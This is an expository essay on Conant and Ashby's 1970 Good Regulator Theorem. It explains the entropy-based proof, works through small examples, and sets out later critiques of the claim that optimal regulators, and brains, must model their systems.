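# Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System"

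## What did Conant and Ashby ask, and what did they mean by good regulation?

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* is a nine-page paper by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, published in the *International Journal of Systems Science* in 1970. It belongs to cybernetics, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener named in 1948 and defined as the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The paper's main result, which later writers call the Good Regulator Theorem, is about regulators, which act to keep results steady while circumstances change. A control tower and a brain are both examples. Conant and Ashby conclude that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates.

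Ashby (1903–1972) was an English psychiatrist who came to cybernetics by asking how a brain adapts. According to the University of Illinois Archives, he demonstrated his homeostat, a machine that returns to equilibrium after a disturbance, at the 1952 Macy Conference, where he met Wiener and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. He moved to the University of Illinois in 1960 and stayed until he retired in 1970. Conant worked in information engineering at the university's Chicago campus, and Peter Asaro's *Bibliography* (1999) of Ashby's work lists a 1967 report on regulatory systems by the two men. The collection *Facets of Systems Science* reprinted the paper in 1991, and James Crutchfield wrote a commentary on it, *Requisite Complexity*, for the Santa Fe Institute's *Foundational Papers in Complexity Science*.

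By 1970 people were building models of the air traffic around New York, the hormone balances of pregnant sheep and the flows of money between banking centres, in the hope that the models might help. A sponsor could object that some other method would work better and that the model was a waste of time. Conant and Ashby asked whether modelling is optional or whether regulation requires it. If regulation does require it, the designer of an airport's control system could start by building a model without worrying that the work would be useless, and students of the brain would learn something about what a brain has to do. The answer depends on what counts as good regulation, and to define that they drew on Ashby's earlier work.

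### The law of requisite variety

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) treats regulation as a game between two players. D, the source of disturbance, picks a row of a table. R, the regulator, sees the row and picks a column. The letter where the row and column cross is the outcome, and R wins if it is *a*.

| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | b | a | c |
| **2** | a | c | b |
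| **3** | c | b | a |

In this table R can always win by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. R could also force *b* every time, or *c*.

Now suppose the table has nine rows and still only three columns, and that no outcome appears twice in the same column. To keep getting the same outcome, R has to use a different column for each row. After three rows R has used every column, so the next row must give a different outcome. Nine disturbances met with three moves therefore leave at least three different outcomes. In general, the number of outcomes cannot fall below the number of disturbances divided by the number of moves. If V stands for the logarithm of each number, this gives the law of requisite variety: V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(moves). In Ashby's example, a press photographer has twenty subjects, each needing its own combination of exposure and distance, so the camera must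 have at least twenty settings for all the negatives to come out alike.

Ashby's law limits how well a regulator can do. A designer can use it to work out that three moves are too few, but not what a regulator that reaches the limit must look like inside, or whether it must resemble what it regulates. Conant and Ashby took up this question of form in their 1970 paper. Ashby was already considering it in 1956, when he wrote that he wanted to "deduce the form of R". One version of his law hints at the answer. For a regulator with a given spread of moves, the lower limit on the variability of outcomes is smallest when the disturbance completely determines the move.

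### Five sets and three measures of success

Conant and Ashby took their general description of regulation from Gerd Sommerhoff's 1950 book *Analytical Biology*, which distinguishes five sets of events. Their example is a hunter shooting at a passing pheasant.

- Z is the set of all possible outcomes, hits and misses alike.
- G, the goal set, is the part of Z that counts as good: the shot hits the bird.
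- R is the set of events in the regulator, here the variables in the hunter's brain.
- S is the set of events in the rest of the system, meaning everything else in the dynamics of bird and gun.
- D is the set of disturbances: the angle at which the bird comes, the wind, the light, and the posture in which the hunter happens to be standing.

The list of disturbances includes the hunter's posture, and the gun is part of the system. The regulator is therefore only part of the hunter, and anyone applying the scheme has to decide where the regulator ends and the system begins.

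A disturbance d puts the system into a state, φ(d), and also leads the regulator to an action, ρ(d). A fixed function ψ then gives the outcome of any action and state together. In this notation, R is a good regulator for the goal G if

ψ(ρ(d), φ(d)) is in G, for every d in D.

So the hunter is a good regulator if he hits the bird whatever the wind, light and angle. The quantities need not be continuous, or even numerical. The definition also allows for memory, since the variables may depend on earlier events. But it is strict, because a single disturbance that leads to a miss, however rare, disqualifies the regulator.

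Conant and Ashby mention two other ways to measure success. When outcomes lie on a numerical scale, success can mean a small root-mean-square, which is the square root of the average squared deviation. The other measure, which they adopt for the rest of the paper, is the entropy of the outcome, H(Z). Regulation is then successful when H(Z) is as small as possible.

Entropy, in Shannon's sense, measures in bits how spread out a set of probabilities is:

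H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes. Take a hunter for whom only hits and misses matter. If he hits half the time, H(Z) is −(½ log₂ ½ + ½ log₂ ½), which is 1 bit, the most that two outcomes can give. If he hits nine times in ten, H(Z) falls to about 0.47 bits. If he always hits, it is zero. An optimal regulator need not reach zero. It only has to do as well as the situation allows, given how often each state of the system occurs.

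Conant and Ashby chose entropy because it applies to outcomes that have names but no magnitudes. Their examples are the species of fish a trawler catches and the chain of amino acids produced by a ribosome, the cell's protein-making machinery. Species such as cod and herring can't be averaged, but entropy can measure how evenly the catch is divided between them.

Conant and Ashby add that, on a numerical scale, the two measures tend to agree, since a constant outcome makes both zero. This is true only if deviations are measured from the outcomes' own average. A constant outcome far from a target has a large root-mean-square deviation from that target but zero entropy. Even when deviations are measured from the average, the two measures can rank regulators in opposite orders, because entropy depends on how often each outcome occurs and not on how far apart the outcomes are. Conant and Ashby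 allow for this when they call the measures essentially independent. For example, a room that is at 20°C half the time and 20.1°C the other half has an entropy of 1 bit and a root-mean-square deviation of 0.05 degrees. A room that is at 20°C nine-tenths of the time and 100°C the rest has an entropy of only 0.47 bits but a deviation of 24 degrees.

Using entropy also brings in probabilities, which the goal-set definition did not use. A regulator that fails once in a million cases is not good by Sommerhoff's standard, but it is nearly perfect by the entropy standard, with an entropy of about 0.00002 bits.

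### Regulation by cause and by error

Many familiar regulators respond to an error after it has happened. Conant and Ashby call these error-controlled, and contrast them with cause-controlled regulators, which respond to the disturbance itself. They illustrate the difference with the way a cow regulates its temperature. When the cow's blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. This reflex is error-controlled because the blood has to cool first. But if ice-cold air is driven past the cow, a sensitive thermometer in its brain shows the temperature rising without falling first. The nervous system has sensed the cold at the skin and acted before the error could occur, and the error-controlled reflex serves only as a reserve.

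Conant and Ashby call error control primitive and "demonstrably inferior" because it can never bring H(Z) down to zero. They take this from Conant's *The Information Transfer Required in Regulatory Processes* (1969), which describes error-controlled regulators as coding devices that exploit constraints in the sequence of inputs. Ashby's table game shows the difficulty. If R saw only the outcome, and two different disturbances led to the same outcome, R would make the same move in both cases, and that outcome would appear twice in one column. But no outcome appears twice in a column, so different disturbances must give different outcomes, and R has achieved nothing. Ashby also gives a less formal reason, which is that the more nearly constant a regulator holds the outcome, the less information it can get from the outcome about the disturbances.

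Real error control is not fully subject to this limit because it works over time and by degrees. A small drop in temperature gives the regulator the information it needs to prevent a large one. In 1956 Ashby thought this kind of regulation "of the greatest practical importance" and spent most of the rest of his book on it. Conant and Ashby judged it more harshly in 1970, but they were comparing the best that each type of control could do in principle. Cause control reaches its best only if the regulator can sense every cause that matters in time to act on it.

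Richard Kennaway makes this point in the comments on Alfred Harwood's *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*. Harwood's standard example is a thermostat that measures changes in the temperature outside. Kennaway objects that an ordinary room thermostat measures only the temperature of the room. To do without that reading, a designer would have to know the weather, the conductivity of the walls, the power of the heater and how many people and pets were giving off heat, and would still need a thermometer to calibrate the system. This seems right as engineering. It doesn't contradict Conant's result about zero entropy, but it makes the word "inferior" much less of a criticism in practice. The 1970 paper concentrates on cause-controlled regulation from here on, though Conant and Ashby say that much of what follows also holds for the other kind.

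### Is low entropy enough for good regulation?

Once H(Z) is the measure of success, the goal set G no longer matters. Harwood repeats an example from Daniel Scholten, who wrote an earlier primer on the theorem, in which a thermostat brings a room to 350°F with near certainty. If it does so every time, the entropy of the outcome is zero and no regulator can score better. Similarly, in Ashby's three-by-three game, R can get *a* every time, *b* every time or *c* every time. The entropy is zero in all three cases, although only one of these outcomes wins.

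Entropy depends only on how probable the outcomes are, not on which ones are good, so sorting them into good and bad and minimising the entropy of that division does not bring the goal back. A hunter who hits nine birds in ten and one who misses nine in ten both score 0.47 bits. A hunter who never shoots hits no birds and scores zero, so by this measure he is a better regulator than either. Minimising entropy therefore favours certain failure whenever it is available and certain success is not.

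Conant and Ashby set out the three measures side by side and say which one they will use. Ashby knew what it leaves out. In 1956 he had written that a good thermostat must hold the temperature within close limits and that those limits must be the desired ones. He also assumed throughout that book that someone outside the regulator had already settled the goal. One could therefore read the 1970 definition as a measure of how firmly a regulator can hold an outcome, with someone else choosing the outcome. But a regulator may be able to hold one outcome and not another. In a second table of Ashby's, with five disturbances and four moves, R can always force *a* but cannot always force *b*, so its ability to hold *a* is of no use if *b* is the goal.

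Harwood's defence, in the discussion below his later post, *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, is that low entropy is often necessary for reaching a goal, though never sufficient. A thermostat could average 25°C by letting the room vary evenly between −25°C and 75°C, but a better one would keep it in a narrow band around 25°C. Kennaway answers that a bad thermostat could keep it in an equally narrow band around 40°C. Both are right, but low entropy is not always necessary. If the goal is to keep a water bath between 36°C and 37°C, the temperature may take eight distinguishable values inside that range equally often. H(Z) is then 3 bits, and every outcome is good. Harwood partly concedes the point about the name, suggesting that "Good Entropy-Reducer Theorem" might have suited the result better.

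John Wentworth, who has reworked the theorem for regulators that maximise expected utility, offers a more ambitious defence in the comments under his own post. He proposes to build the goal into the outcome variable. Let U be the utility of a result, shifted by a constant so that it is never above zero, and let Z be a string of random coin flips whose entropy, once U is known, is exactly −U bits. A utility of 0 gives no flips, −1 gives one fair flip, −2 gives two, and a biased coin makes up any fraction. Worse results produce more randomness, so minimising the entropy of Z should amount to maximising expected utility.

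It very nearly does, but the equivalence is not exact. The construction fixes the entropy of Z *given* U, and the average of that, H(Z|U), is indeed −E[U], the expected utility with its sign reversed. The entropy that Conant and Ashby minimise is H(Z), and

H(Z) = H(Z|U) + I(Z;U) = −E[U] + I(Z;U),

where I(Z;U), the mutual information, is the number of bits that seeing Z gives about U. Compare a policy that always yields a utility of −1 with one that yields 0 half the time and −1 the other half. The mixed policy is better, with an average of −0.5 against −1. But under the steady policy Z is always one fair flip, which is 1 bit. Under the mixed policy Z contains no flip half the time, heads a quarter of the time and tails a quarter of the time, which comes to 1.5 bits. Minimising H(Z) therefore picks the worse policy. A cleverer coding can make the extra term smaller, but it cannot remove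 it as long as utility varies, since different utilities require different distributions of Z, and seeing Z will then always reveal something about U.

Minimising H(Z|U) instead would restore the match with expected utility, but that is a different criterion from the one in the paper. The coin flips also make Z random even when the action and the state of the system are known, whereas Conant and Ashby assume that ψ determines the outcome. Wentworth accepts that their proof does not work for his construction.

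## What does the theorem say, and how is it proved?

Conant and Ashby's theorem is that the actions of "the simplest optimal regulator R of a reguland S" are "related to the events S by a mapping", written h: S → R. "Reguland" is their word for the system, and an optimal regulator minimises H(Z). A mapping is a function that gives each state of the system exactly one action, though several states, or all of them, may share the same action. Among the policies that minimise H(Z), the simplest are those in which the state of the system determines the action. Less formally, Conant and Ashby describe the regulator's actions as "merely the system's actions as seen through a mapping".

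The proof is short and needs only one fact about entropy, but readers have had trouble working out what it assumes. The mathematical physicist John Baez wrote in a 2016 blog post, *The Internal Model Principle*, that he got stuck on the paper because its hypotheses and conclusion were not clearly stated. He offered his own guess at the core of the theorem.

### What is given, chosen and assumed

Two things are given: the outcome function ψ and p(S), the probabilities of the system's states. The designer of the regulator chooses the policy p(R|S), which is the probability of each action in each state. Together these determine how often each outcome occurs:

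p(z) = Σ p(s) p(r|s),

where the sum runs over every pair of action r and state s for which ψ(r, s) = z. The entropy H(Z) follows from these probabilities. The designer's problem is to find the policy with the lowest entropy, and the candidates include policies that toss coins.

Conant and Ashby make four assumptions:

- The function ψ is deterministic, so the action and the state together leave nothing to chance.
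- The probabilities p(S) stay fixed, whatever the regulator does.
- The regulator responds to the state itself. Since p(R|S) can be any table of probabilities, the regulator must be able to tell any two states apart.
- Every optimal policy produces the same outcome probabilities p(Z).

It is hard to make ψ deterministic while also having the regulator respond to the full state. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that one can always make ψ deterministic by counting every source of chance as part of the system. If a gust of wind may deflect the hunter's shot after he fires, the gust becomes part of S. But the proof then requires the hunter to be able to respond to the gust before it comes.

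### An example with three states

Suppose the system has three states and the regulator has two actions, r1 and r2.

| State | Probability | Outcome of r1 | Outcome of r2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 0.2 | a | b |
| s2 | 0.5 | a | a |
| s3 | 0.3 | b | b |

The regulator's action affects the outcome only in s1. If the regulator tosses a coin there to choose between r1 and r2, outcome *a* has probability 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 and *b* has 0.4, so the entropy H(Z) is 0.971 bits. If it always plays r1 in s1, the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, and the entropy falls to 0.881 bits. If it always plays r2 there, *a* and *b* are equally likely and the entropy is 1 bit.

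So r1 is the best action in s1 because *a* is already the more common outcome in the other two states, and adding to it makes the distribution more lopsided. Nothing about s1 itself favours *a* over *b*. Wentworth notes that a designer minimising entropy can't pick the best action for each state separately, as a designer maximising expected utility can, because the choice in one state can affect which choice is best in another.

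### Why an optimal regulator never mixes outcomes

Conant and Ashby's lemma is that if a policy is optimal, then in any state that can occur, all the actions it uses lead to the same outcome. A coin toss between different outcomes can therefore never be the best policy. In the example, the coin toss is better than always playing r2 but worse than always playing r1.

To prove it, suppose that an optimal policy breaks this rule. In some state s it sometimes plays r1, which leads to outcome z₁, and sometimes r2, which leads to a different outcome z₂. Let p₁ and p₂ be the overall probabilities of z₁ and z₂, counting all states. Now change the policy in state s alone, by moving a small amount of probability Δ from r2 to r1. The probability of z₁ rises to p₁ + Δ, that of z₂ falls to p₂ − Δ, and every other outcome keeps the probability it had. The entropy becomes

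H(Z) = C − (p₁ + Δ) log₂(p₁ + Δ) − (p₂ − Δ) log₂(p₂ − Δ),

where C is the contribution of the other outcomes. The slope of this curve is log₂[(p₂ − Δ)/(p₁ + Δ)], which falls steadily as Δ grows. A curve whose slope always falls is strictly concave. It has the shape of an arch, or part of one, and its lowest point is always at one of its two ends.

The original policy, at Δ = 0, lies between the ends of the curve because it uses both actions in state s, so Δ can be negative or positive. Some other value of Δ must therefore give a lower entropy, which contradicts the assumption that the policy was optimal. At each end of the curve, the regulator no longer uses one of the two actions in state s. In the example, if the regulator starts from the coin toss in s1, Δ ranges from −0.1 to 0.1, and the entropy is 1 bit at one end and 0.881 bits at the other.

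Conant and Ashby give a briefer version of this argument. They choose the sign of Δ that makes the two probabilities more unequal, and rely on the "useful and fundamental" property that greater imbalance lowers entropy. Shannon (1948) introduced the measure in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* and listed the same property in reverse, that any change that makes the probabilities more nearly equal increases the entropy.

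The lemma depends on measuring success by entropy. If the regulator were maximising an average score, it could toss a coin between two equally good actions without lowering the average. With entropy, tossing a coin between actions that lead to different outcomes spreads out the distribution of outcomes, and the regulator is supposed to reduce that spread.

### Where the word "must" comes from

The lemma makes the outcome a function of the state, but the regulator may still randomise among actions that lead to the same outcome. To get from the lemma to the theorem, Conant and Ashby choose one action that the policy already uses in each state, give it probability 1 and discard the rest. This does not change the outcome in any state, so H(Z) stays at its minimum. The policy now assigns exactly one action to each state, so it is a mapping. Conant and Ashby call this the simplest optimal policy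 "in an obvious sense".

In the three-state example, an optimal regulator has to play r1 in s1 but can do anything in s2 and s3. Two actions are possible in each of those states, so there are four simplest optimal regulators, including one that plays r1 in every state.

Some optimal regulators are not mappings, because the state of the system does not determine what they do. A regulator that plays r1 in s1 and tosses a coin in s2 and s3 has an entropy of 0.881 bits, the same as the other four. The lemma allows this regulator, and only the pruning step removes it. The "must" in the paper's title therefore depends on requiring the regulator to be simple as well as successful.

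Straight after the proof, Conant and Ashby concede that some optimal regulators are not models of their systems, and call these "unnecessarily complex". The theorem therefore needs a simplicity condition, which the title omits by referring to "every good regulator". Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, conclude that the paper does not strictly prove what its title claims, even in its own terms, and they credit Baez and Wentworth with noticing this earlier. Summaries can easily omit the simplicity condition too. Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, describes the theorem as showing that, under certain conditions, "any optimal controller must embody a model" of what it regulates. This description is correct only if those conditions include simplicity.

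Once "simplest" means "never randomises", the simplest optimal regulator is a mapping by definition, because it takes exactly one action for each state. Conant and Ashby had to prove that an optimal regulator of this kind exists, so that a designer can rule out randomness without making regulation worse.

A regulator has nothing to gain from being unpredictable, because Conant and Ashby hold p(S) fixed. They call the system the regulator's opponent, but it never adapts. In some games the best strategy is random, because an opponent can adapt. For example, a rock-paper-scissors player who always chooses rock will soon lose to an opponent who notices. If the system could learn the regulator's habits and exploit them, p(S) would depend on the policy and the proof would no longer apply.

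Conant and Ashby mention that the result is useful in practice because anyone looking for the best regulator needs to search only among the mappings. In the example there are infinitely many policies but only 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 mappings. The number of mappings is finite if the states and actions are, but it grows quickly. Ten actions and twenty states give 10²⁰ mappings. Most of these may be poor regulators, since being a mapping does not make a policy good. In the example, always playing r2 is a mapping, but it does worse than tossing a coin in s1.

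"Simplest" also has a narrow meaning here. The four simplest optimal regulators in the example count as equally simple because none of them randomises. But the one that always plays r1 needs no information about the system, and therefore no sensors, while each of the others has to distinguish at least some of the states.

### The best mapping depends on how often each state occurs

Swapping the probabilities of s2 and s3 makes s2 occur 0.3 of the time and s3 0.5 of the time, but leaves ψ unchanged, so each action still has the same effect in each state. Outcome *b* is now more common than *a* in these two states. Playing r1 in s1 makes *a* and *b* equally likely, which gives an entropy of 1 bit, while playing r2 there gives 0.881 bits. The best action in s1 has therefore changed from r1 to r2, and the regulator that always plays r1 has gone from one of the best to one of the worst.

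The optimal regulator can depend on the probabilities of the states, as the swap shows. When Harwood explained the original theorem, he wrote that changing these probabilities would change the final entropy but not the optimal regulator. This is true in the example he was discussing because the regulator can force the same outcome in every state, which gives zero entropy, the minimum, whatever the probabilities are. Conant and Ashby allow p(S) to change slowly over time, and correctly say that the mapping h will change with it, so that a changing system needs "a time-varying model".

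In the same example, the assumption that all optimal policies produce the same outcome probabilities can fail. Let s2 and s3 each have probability 0.4. If the regulator plays r1 in s1, *a* has probability 0.6 and *b* has 0.4. If it plays r2 there, the probabilities are reversed. Both policies give an outcome entropy of 0.971 bits, so there are two different optimal distributions. But tossing a coin to choose between r1 and r2 in s1 makes *a* and *b* equally likely and raises the entropy to 1 bit. Randomising between different outcomes is still worse than not randomising, as the lemma requires.

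The proof doesn't need this assumption. The argument with Δ starts from a single policy and improves it, and the pruning step doesn't change that policy's outcome probabilities, so neither step compares one optimal policy with another. Conant and Ashby said that they made the assumption only to keep the proof simple, and that dropping it would not affect the proof in any essential way.

In *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, Harwood gives a proof that makes this explicit. Suppose that in one situation a regulator plays one action with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. Let Q₁ be the overall distribution of outcomes if it always played the first action there, and Q₂ the distribution if it always played the second. The actual distribution is then a mixture of the two, and because entropy is concave,

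H(qQ₁ + (1 − q)Q₂) ≥ qH(Q₁) + (1 − q)H(Q₂).

The two sides are equal only if Q₁ and Q₂ are the same. If they differ, the mixture has a higher entropy than at least one of them. If they differ but have equal entropies, as in the example with 0.4 and 0.4, the mixture has a higher entropy than both.

Harwood's argument also works when ψ is not deterministic. If an action and a state determine only the probabilities of the outcomes, an optimal regulator can still randomise only between actions that lead to the same outcome probabilities. So the theorem holds without two of its four assumptions, but it still requires fixed probabilities for the states and some account of what information reaches the regulator.

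### Does the regulator respond to the disturbance or to the system?

In the paper's diagram for cause-controlled regulation, the regulator responds to the disturbance D, so its policy should be p(R|D), but the proof uses p(R|S) and does not include D. Wentworth complains that Conant and Ashby have replaced the problem with one that is not equivalent, without telling the reader.

For example, let S be the result of a fair coin toss, R a call of heads or tails, and Z whether the call is right. A regulator that responds to S can be right every time, which makes the entropy of Z zero. A regulator that receives no information about the toss is right half the time whatever it calls, so the entropy of Z is 1 bit.

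But the two problems do have the same solution if the disturbance fixes the state of the system. A regulator that receives D can then work out the state, so it can carry out any policy p(R|S). And it gains nothing from knowing more about D than the state, because the outcome depends only on the action and the state. The lowest achievable entropy is therefore the same in both problems, and the lemma and the pruning step still apply. The result is that

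ρ(d) = h(φ(d)), for every disturbance d,

where φ(d) and ρ(d) are the state and the action that follow from d. Wentworth thinks this is probably what Conant and Ashby intended, and Harwood agrees that the original proof holds in this case. The paper supports their reading, since it defines φ as a mapping from D to S, which is to say that the disturbance fixes the state. The switch from D to S is a gap in the explanation, then, but not an error in the proof for the set-up that Conant and Ashby define.

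The word "simplest" needs some care. Suppose that snow and fog both put an airport into state s2, where r1 and r2 have the same outcome, and that the control tower plays r1 when it snows and r2 when there is fog. The tower never chooses at random, and its regulation may be optimal. Yet its action is not a function of the airport's state, because it uses both r1 and r2 in s2. For the theorem to hold, this too must count as unnecessary complexity. The proof implicitly treats it that way, because p(R|S) records only how often each action occurs in each state, so a tower that distinguishes snow from fog looks the same as one that randomises.

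Conant and Ashby saw an advantage in leaving the regulator's inputs out of the proof. They argued that the theorem therefore applies equally to cause-controlled regulation and to error-controlled regulation, in which information about D reaches the regulator only through the system. They added that the modelling is stronger under cause control, where the regulator and the system receive the same input and a mapping relates their outputs. Wentworth, replying to a comment on his post, calls the theorem trivial for feedback control. If the regulator receives the state of the system directly, the theorem requires only that its actions contain no needless randomness.

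## Does the theorem show that regulators, and brains, must be models?

Whether the theorem is about models depends on what counts as one. Conant and Ashby found "model" much harder to define than "regulation", and they found no natural boundary between models and everything else. They begin with an undisputed model, a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral at about 1/100 scale, and gradually move away from it. A relief model of Switzerland may exaggerate the heights relative to the horizontal distances. Mercator's projection distorts the land it shows, and a subway map keeps only the connections between stations. Working models also vary. Electrons flowing through a net of conducting sheets can accurately reproduce the flow of underground water in Arizona, but a model sailing boat does not behave in proportion to a full-sized one.

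Conant and Ashby next tried isomorphism, an idea that began in group theory. A homomorphism is a mapping h that preserves a group's operation, so combining two elements and then applying h gives the same result as applying h to each and then combining. Sorting whole numbers into even and odd preserves addition in this way, because whether a sum is even depends only on whether each number is. If h is also one-to-one, so that it merges no elements, it is an isomorphism. For machines, they borrowed a definition from Hartmanis and Stearns's 1966 book on sequential machines. One machine is a homomorphic image of another if corresponding inputs, acting on corresponding internal states, always lead to corresponding new states and outputs.

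This definition also has looser variants. One of them ignores the internal states and compares only inputs and outputs. Conant and Ashby concluded that isomorphism has as many possible definitions as "model" does, and that a writer could assert almost anything, including their own title, and "ensure its truth simply by adjusting the definitions". They believed that one case still deserved a special statement:

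ρ(i) = h(σ(i)), for every input i,

where σ(i) is what the system does in response to i, and ρ(i) is what the regulator does. The regulator's action is the system's state seen through the mapping h. This keeps much less than the definition for machines. It leaves out internal states and how they change over time, and h may merge as many states as it likes.

### Isomorphism, model or function?

Conant and Ashby claim in the abstract that the best and simplest regulator must be "isomorphic with the system being regulated", and in the title that it must be a model. They prove only that the regulator's action is a function of the system's state.

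A one-to-one correspondence needs at least as many actions as states. The three-state example in the previous section has only two actions, so no regulator there can be isomorphic with the system in the usual sense, yet four of them are simplest optimal regulators. The abstract is therefore false unless "isomorphic" has the wider meaning that Conant and Ashby give it later in the paper. Even "homomorphic" suggests more than the theorem proves. S and R are plain sets of events, with no operation like addition defined on them, so h has no structure to preserve. The theorem shows only that the regulator always does the same thing in the same state.

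In some problems this is enough to make the word "model" fit. Suppose the system's state s is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2, the regulator's action r can also be 0, 1 or 2, and the outcome z is the remainder after dividing s − r by 3.

| Regulator | Actions in states 0, 1, 2 | Outcomes | H(Z) in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always acts alike | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 2 | 1.585 |
| Singles out state 0 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.918 |
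| Copies the state | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Swaps 1 and 2 | 0, 2, 1 | 0, 2, 1 | 1.585 |

Copying the state removes all the variation in the outcome. Adding 1 or 2 to the state (mod 3) works equally well, but no other policy removes it all. A random policy can't, because in each state only one action produces any given outcome. All three optimal regulators are one-to-one, so anyone who knows the rule can work out the system's state from the regulator's action. In this problem, the title and abstract are both true without the simplicity condition.

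This happens because a constant outcome requires a different action in each state, as in Ashby's three-by-three game. In other problems, an optimal regulator may ignore the system, like the one that always plays r1 in the earlier example. Harwood, in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, doesn't think it sensible to interpret such a regulator as a model of the system, but it is one by Conant and Ashby's definition. By the same definition, a stone on the floor of the control tower is also a model of the air traffic around New York, because it does the same thing whatever the traffic does.

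A regulator can also be a model in this sense without being good. All 27 mappings from states to actions in the mod-3 problem count as models, but only three are optimal. The regulator that swaps 1 and 2 is one-to-one, so its actions reveal the state perfectly, yet it leaves as much variation in the outcome as a regulator that always takes the same action.

### Behaviour and inner workings

People who build models usually reconstruct a system's variables or structure from some information about them. Wentworth argues in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that Conant and Ashby's claim is "simply false" if "making a model" means this. In their proof, the regulator receives the state itself, so it has nothing to reconstruct. In the mod-3 problem, a wire that carries the input straight to the output would be an optimal regulator.

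The claim is more interesting if the regulator receives only the disturbance. Suppose that six kinds of weather, numbered d = 0 to 5, put an airport into one of three states, s = d mod 3, and that the outcome is (s − r) mod 3 as before. A control tower that receives only the weather report, and never observes the airport's state, can hold the outcome constant only if its action matches that state, so it must group the six kinds of weather into the three pairs that produce the same state.

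This is the best case for calling the regulator a model, and it explains why Conant and Ashby thought the modelling "stronger" when the regulator and the system share an input. They say what they mean by "model" right after the theorem, and they warn in the introduction that the title needs qualifications. The theorem holds in their sense of the word, though a reader can still object that the word is badly chosen.

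Even so, the tower could do its job with a list of instructions, one for each of six kinds of weather, that does not include the state of the airport. As Wentworth explains, the regulator is *equivalent* to one that works out the state and then acts on it, but it need not work out the state itself. In *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, Harwood calls the result "behavioural" and not "structural". It restricts which actions can go with which inputs, but not the inner workings that produce those actions. Similarly, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, describe a program that predicts the next board in tic-tac-toe perfectly by looking up the sequence of moves in a table. They think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game.

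This weakens the paper's practical advice. Conant and Ashby say the theorem changes model-making from optional to compulsory, and that the model-maker now has "a rigorous theorem to justify his work". But a sponsor could accept the theorem and still refuse to pay for a model, because trial and error might fill in the tower's list without anyone studying the airport. Conant and Ashby would call the finished list a model. They allow for this when they write that a model may have "simply developed as the regulator was improved". If a model can develop that way, the theorem gives a designer no reason to begin by building one.

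### The argument about brains

Conant and Ashby's argument about the brain runs as follows:

1. The brain is a regulator that works for its owner's survival.
2. Any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible is a model of what it regulates.
3. Therefore the brain must model its environment.

The conclusion that the brain must model its environment needs a further premise, that the brain is as successful and as simple as possible. Conant and Ashby include a condition like this in the abstract, where they write that the brain must form models "so far as it is to be successful and efficient". By the end of the paper they mention the condition only in a parenthesis, and in the last sentence they write that the brain "must" model its environment and that there can no longer be any question about it.

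Conant and Ashby hoped that the theory of regulation would found a "theoretical neurology". They write that students of the brain had assumed for centuries that, since the brain is the organ of thinking, whatever it does is right. Two hundred years earlier, people had thought the same about how the heart pumps. Hydraulic engineers now know what a heart ought to do and can measure its efficiency, and Conant and Ashby expected the theory to supply similar standards for the brain.

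The comparison is good, but it supports a more modest conclusion. An engineer can use the theory of pumping to calculate how much work it takes to move blood against a given pressure, but not to show that the pump must have four chambers. Ashby's law of requisite variety is a standard of this kind, because it holds for any regulator, whatever its internal workings. The theorem, however, covers only regulators that reach the optimum. Engineers measure the heart's efficiency because a heart can fall short of the ideal, and if a brain can too, the theorem does not apply to it.

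Brains are very probably not optimal regulators, because natural selection favours animals that do better than their rivals, and these need not be the best possible. A nearly optimal regulator can also be far from a mapping. In the earlier example where s2 and s3 each have probability 0.4, a regulator that tosses a fair coin in s1 comes within 0.03 bits of the minimum. And low entropy is an odd measure of survival, because an outcome that never changes, such as death, has the lowest possible entropy.

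The brain would also have to be simple in the paper's sense, meaning it never randomises. But a hare fleeing a fox may do well to zigzag unpredictably, because the fox adapts, unlike the system in the proof.

The least realistic premise is that the regulator can tell any two states of the system apart. Harwood gives the example of a regulator that receives only five bits of a ten-bit system state, a case the original theorem does not cover. Virgo and colleagues point out that every embodied agent has incomplete information of this kind, and an animal knows a far smaller share of the state of its surroundings than the regulator in Harwood's example.

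Conant and Ashby also claim that the brain forms its models "in learning", but their proof does not deal with learning. They compare finished policies, with the outcome function and probabilities fixed in advance.

Even if all the premises held, it would follow only that the brain's actions are a function of the state of its environment. A bundle of reflexes could meet that condition. Conant and Ashby hoped that a proof would predict "modes of brain operation that the experimenter could seek", but theirs gives an experimenter no reason to look for an inner map rather than reflexes.

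### Thermostats and simple robots

Critics of the theorem often point to devices that regulate without any obvious model. A room thermostat compares the room's temperature with the setting on its dial and switches the heater on or off. No part of it represents the weather, the walls or the heater's power. Kennaway says in the comments on Harwood's later post that it holds the room at the chosen temperature "without modelling or learning anything".

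The thermostat does not contradict the theorem, because it is an error-controlled regulator and does not minimise H(Z). If we instead count the thermometer's present reading as the state of the system, and the thermostat switches at a single temperature, then its action is a function of the state and it is a model by Conant and Ashby's definition. Bishop and Nasuto (2026) similarly say in *From Maps to Metabolism* that a thermostat contains a model of room temperature "in the relevant sense". They disagree with Kennaway only about what to call a model, not about how the thermostat works. In the everyday sense of "model", Kennaway is right, and the thermostat is a counterexample to Conant and Ashby's title.

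Simple robots raise the same difficulty. Virgo and colleagues write that research on artificial life has produced many agents that do their tasks with no apparent model, and cite work by Valentino Braitenberg and Randall Beer. One of Braitenberg's imagined vehicles has a light sensor on each side, and each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side. If a lamp is on the right, the right sensor makes the left wheel turn faster, and the vehicle steers towards the lamp.

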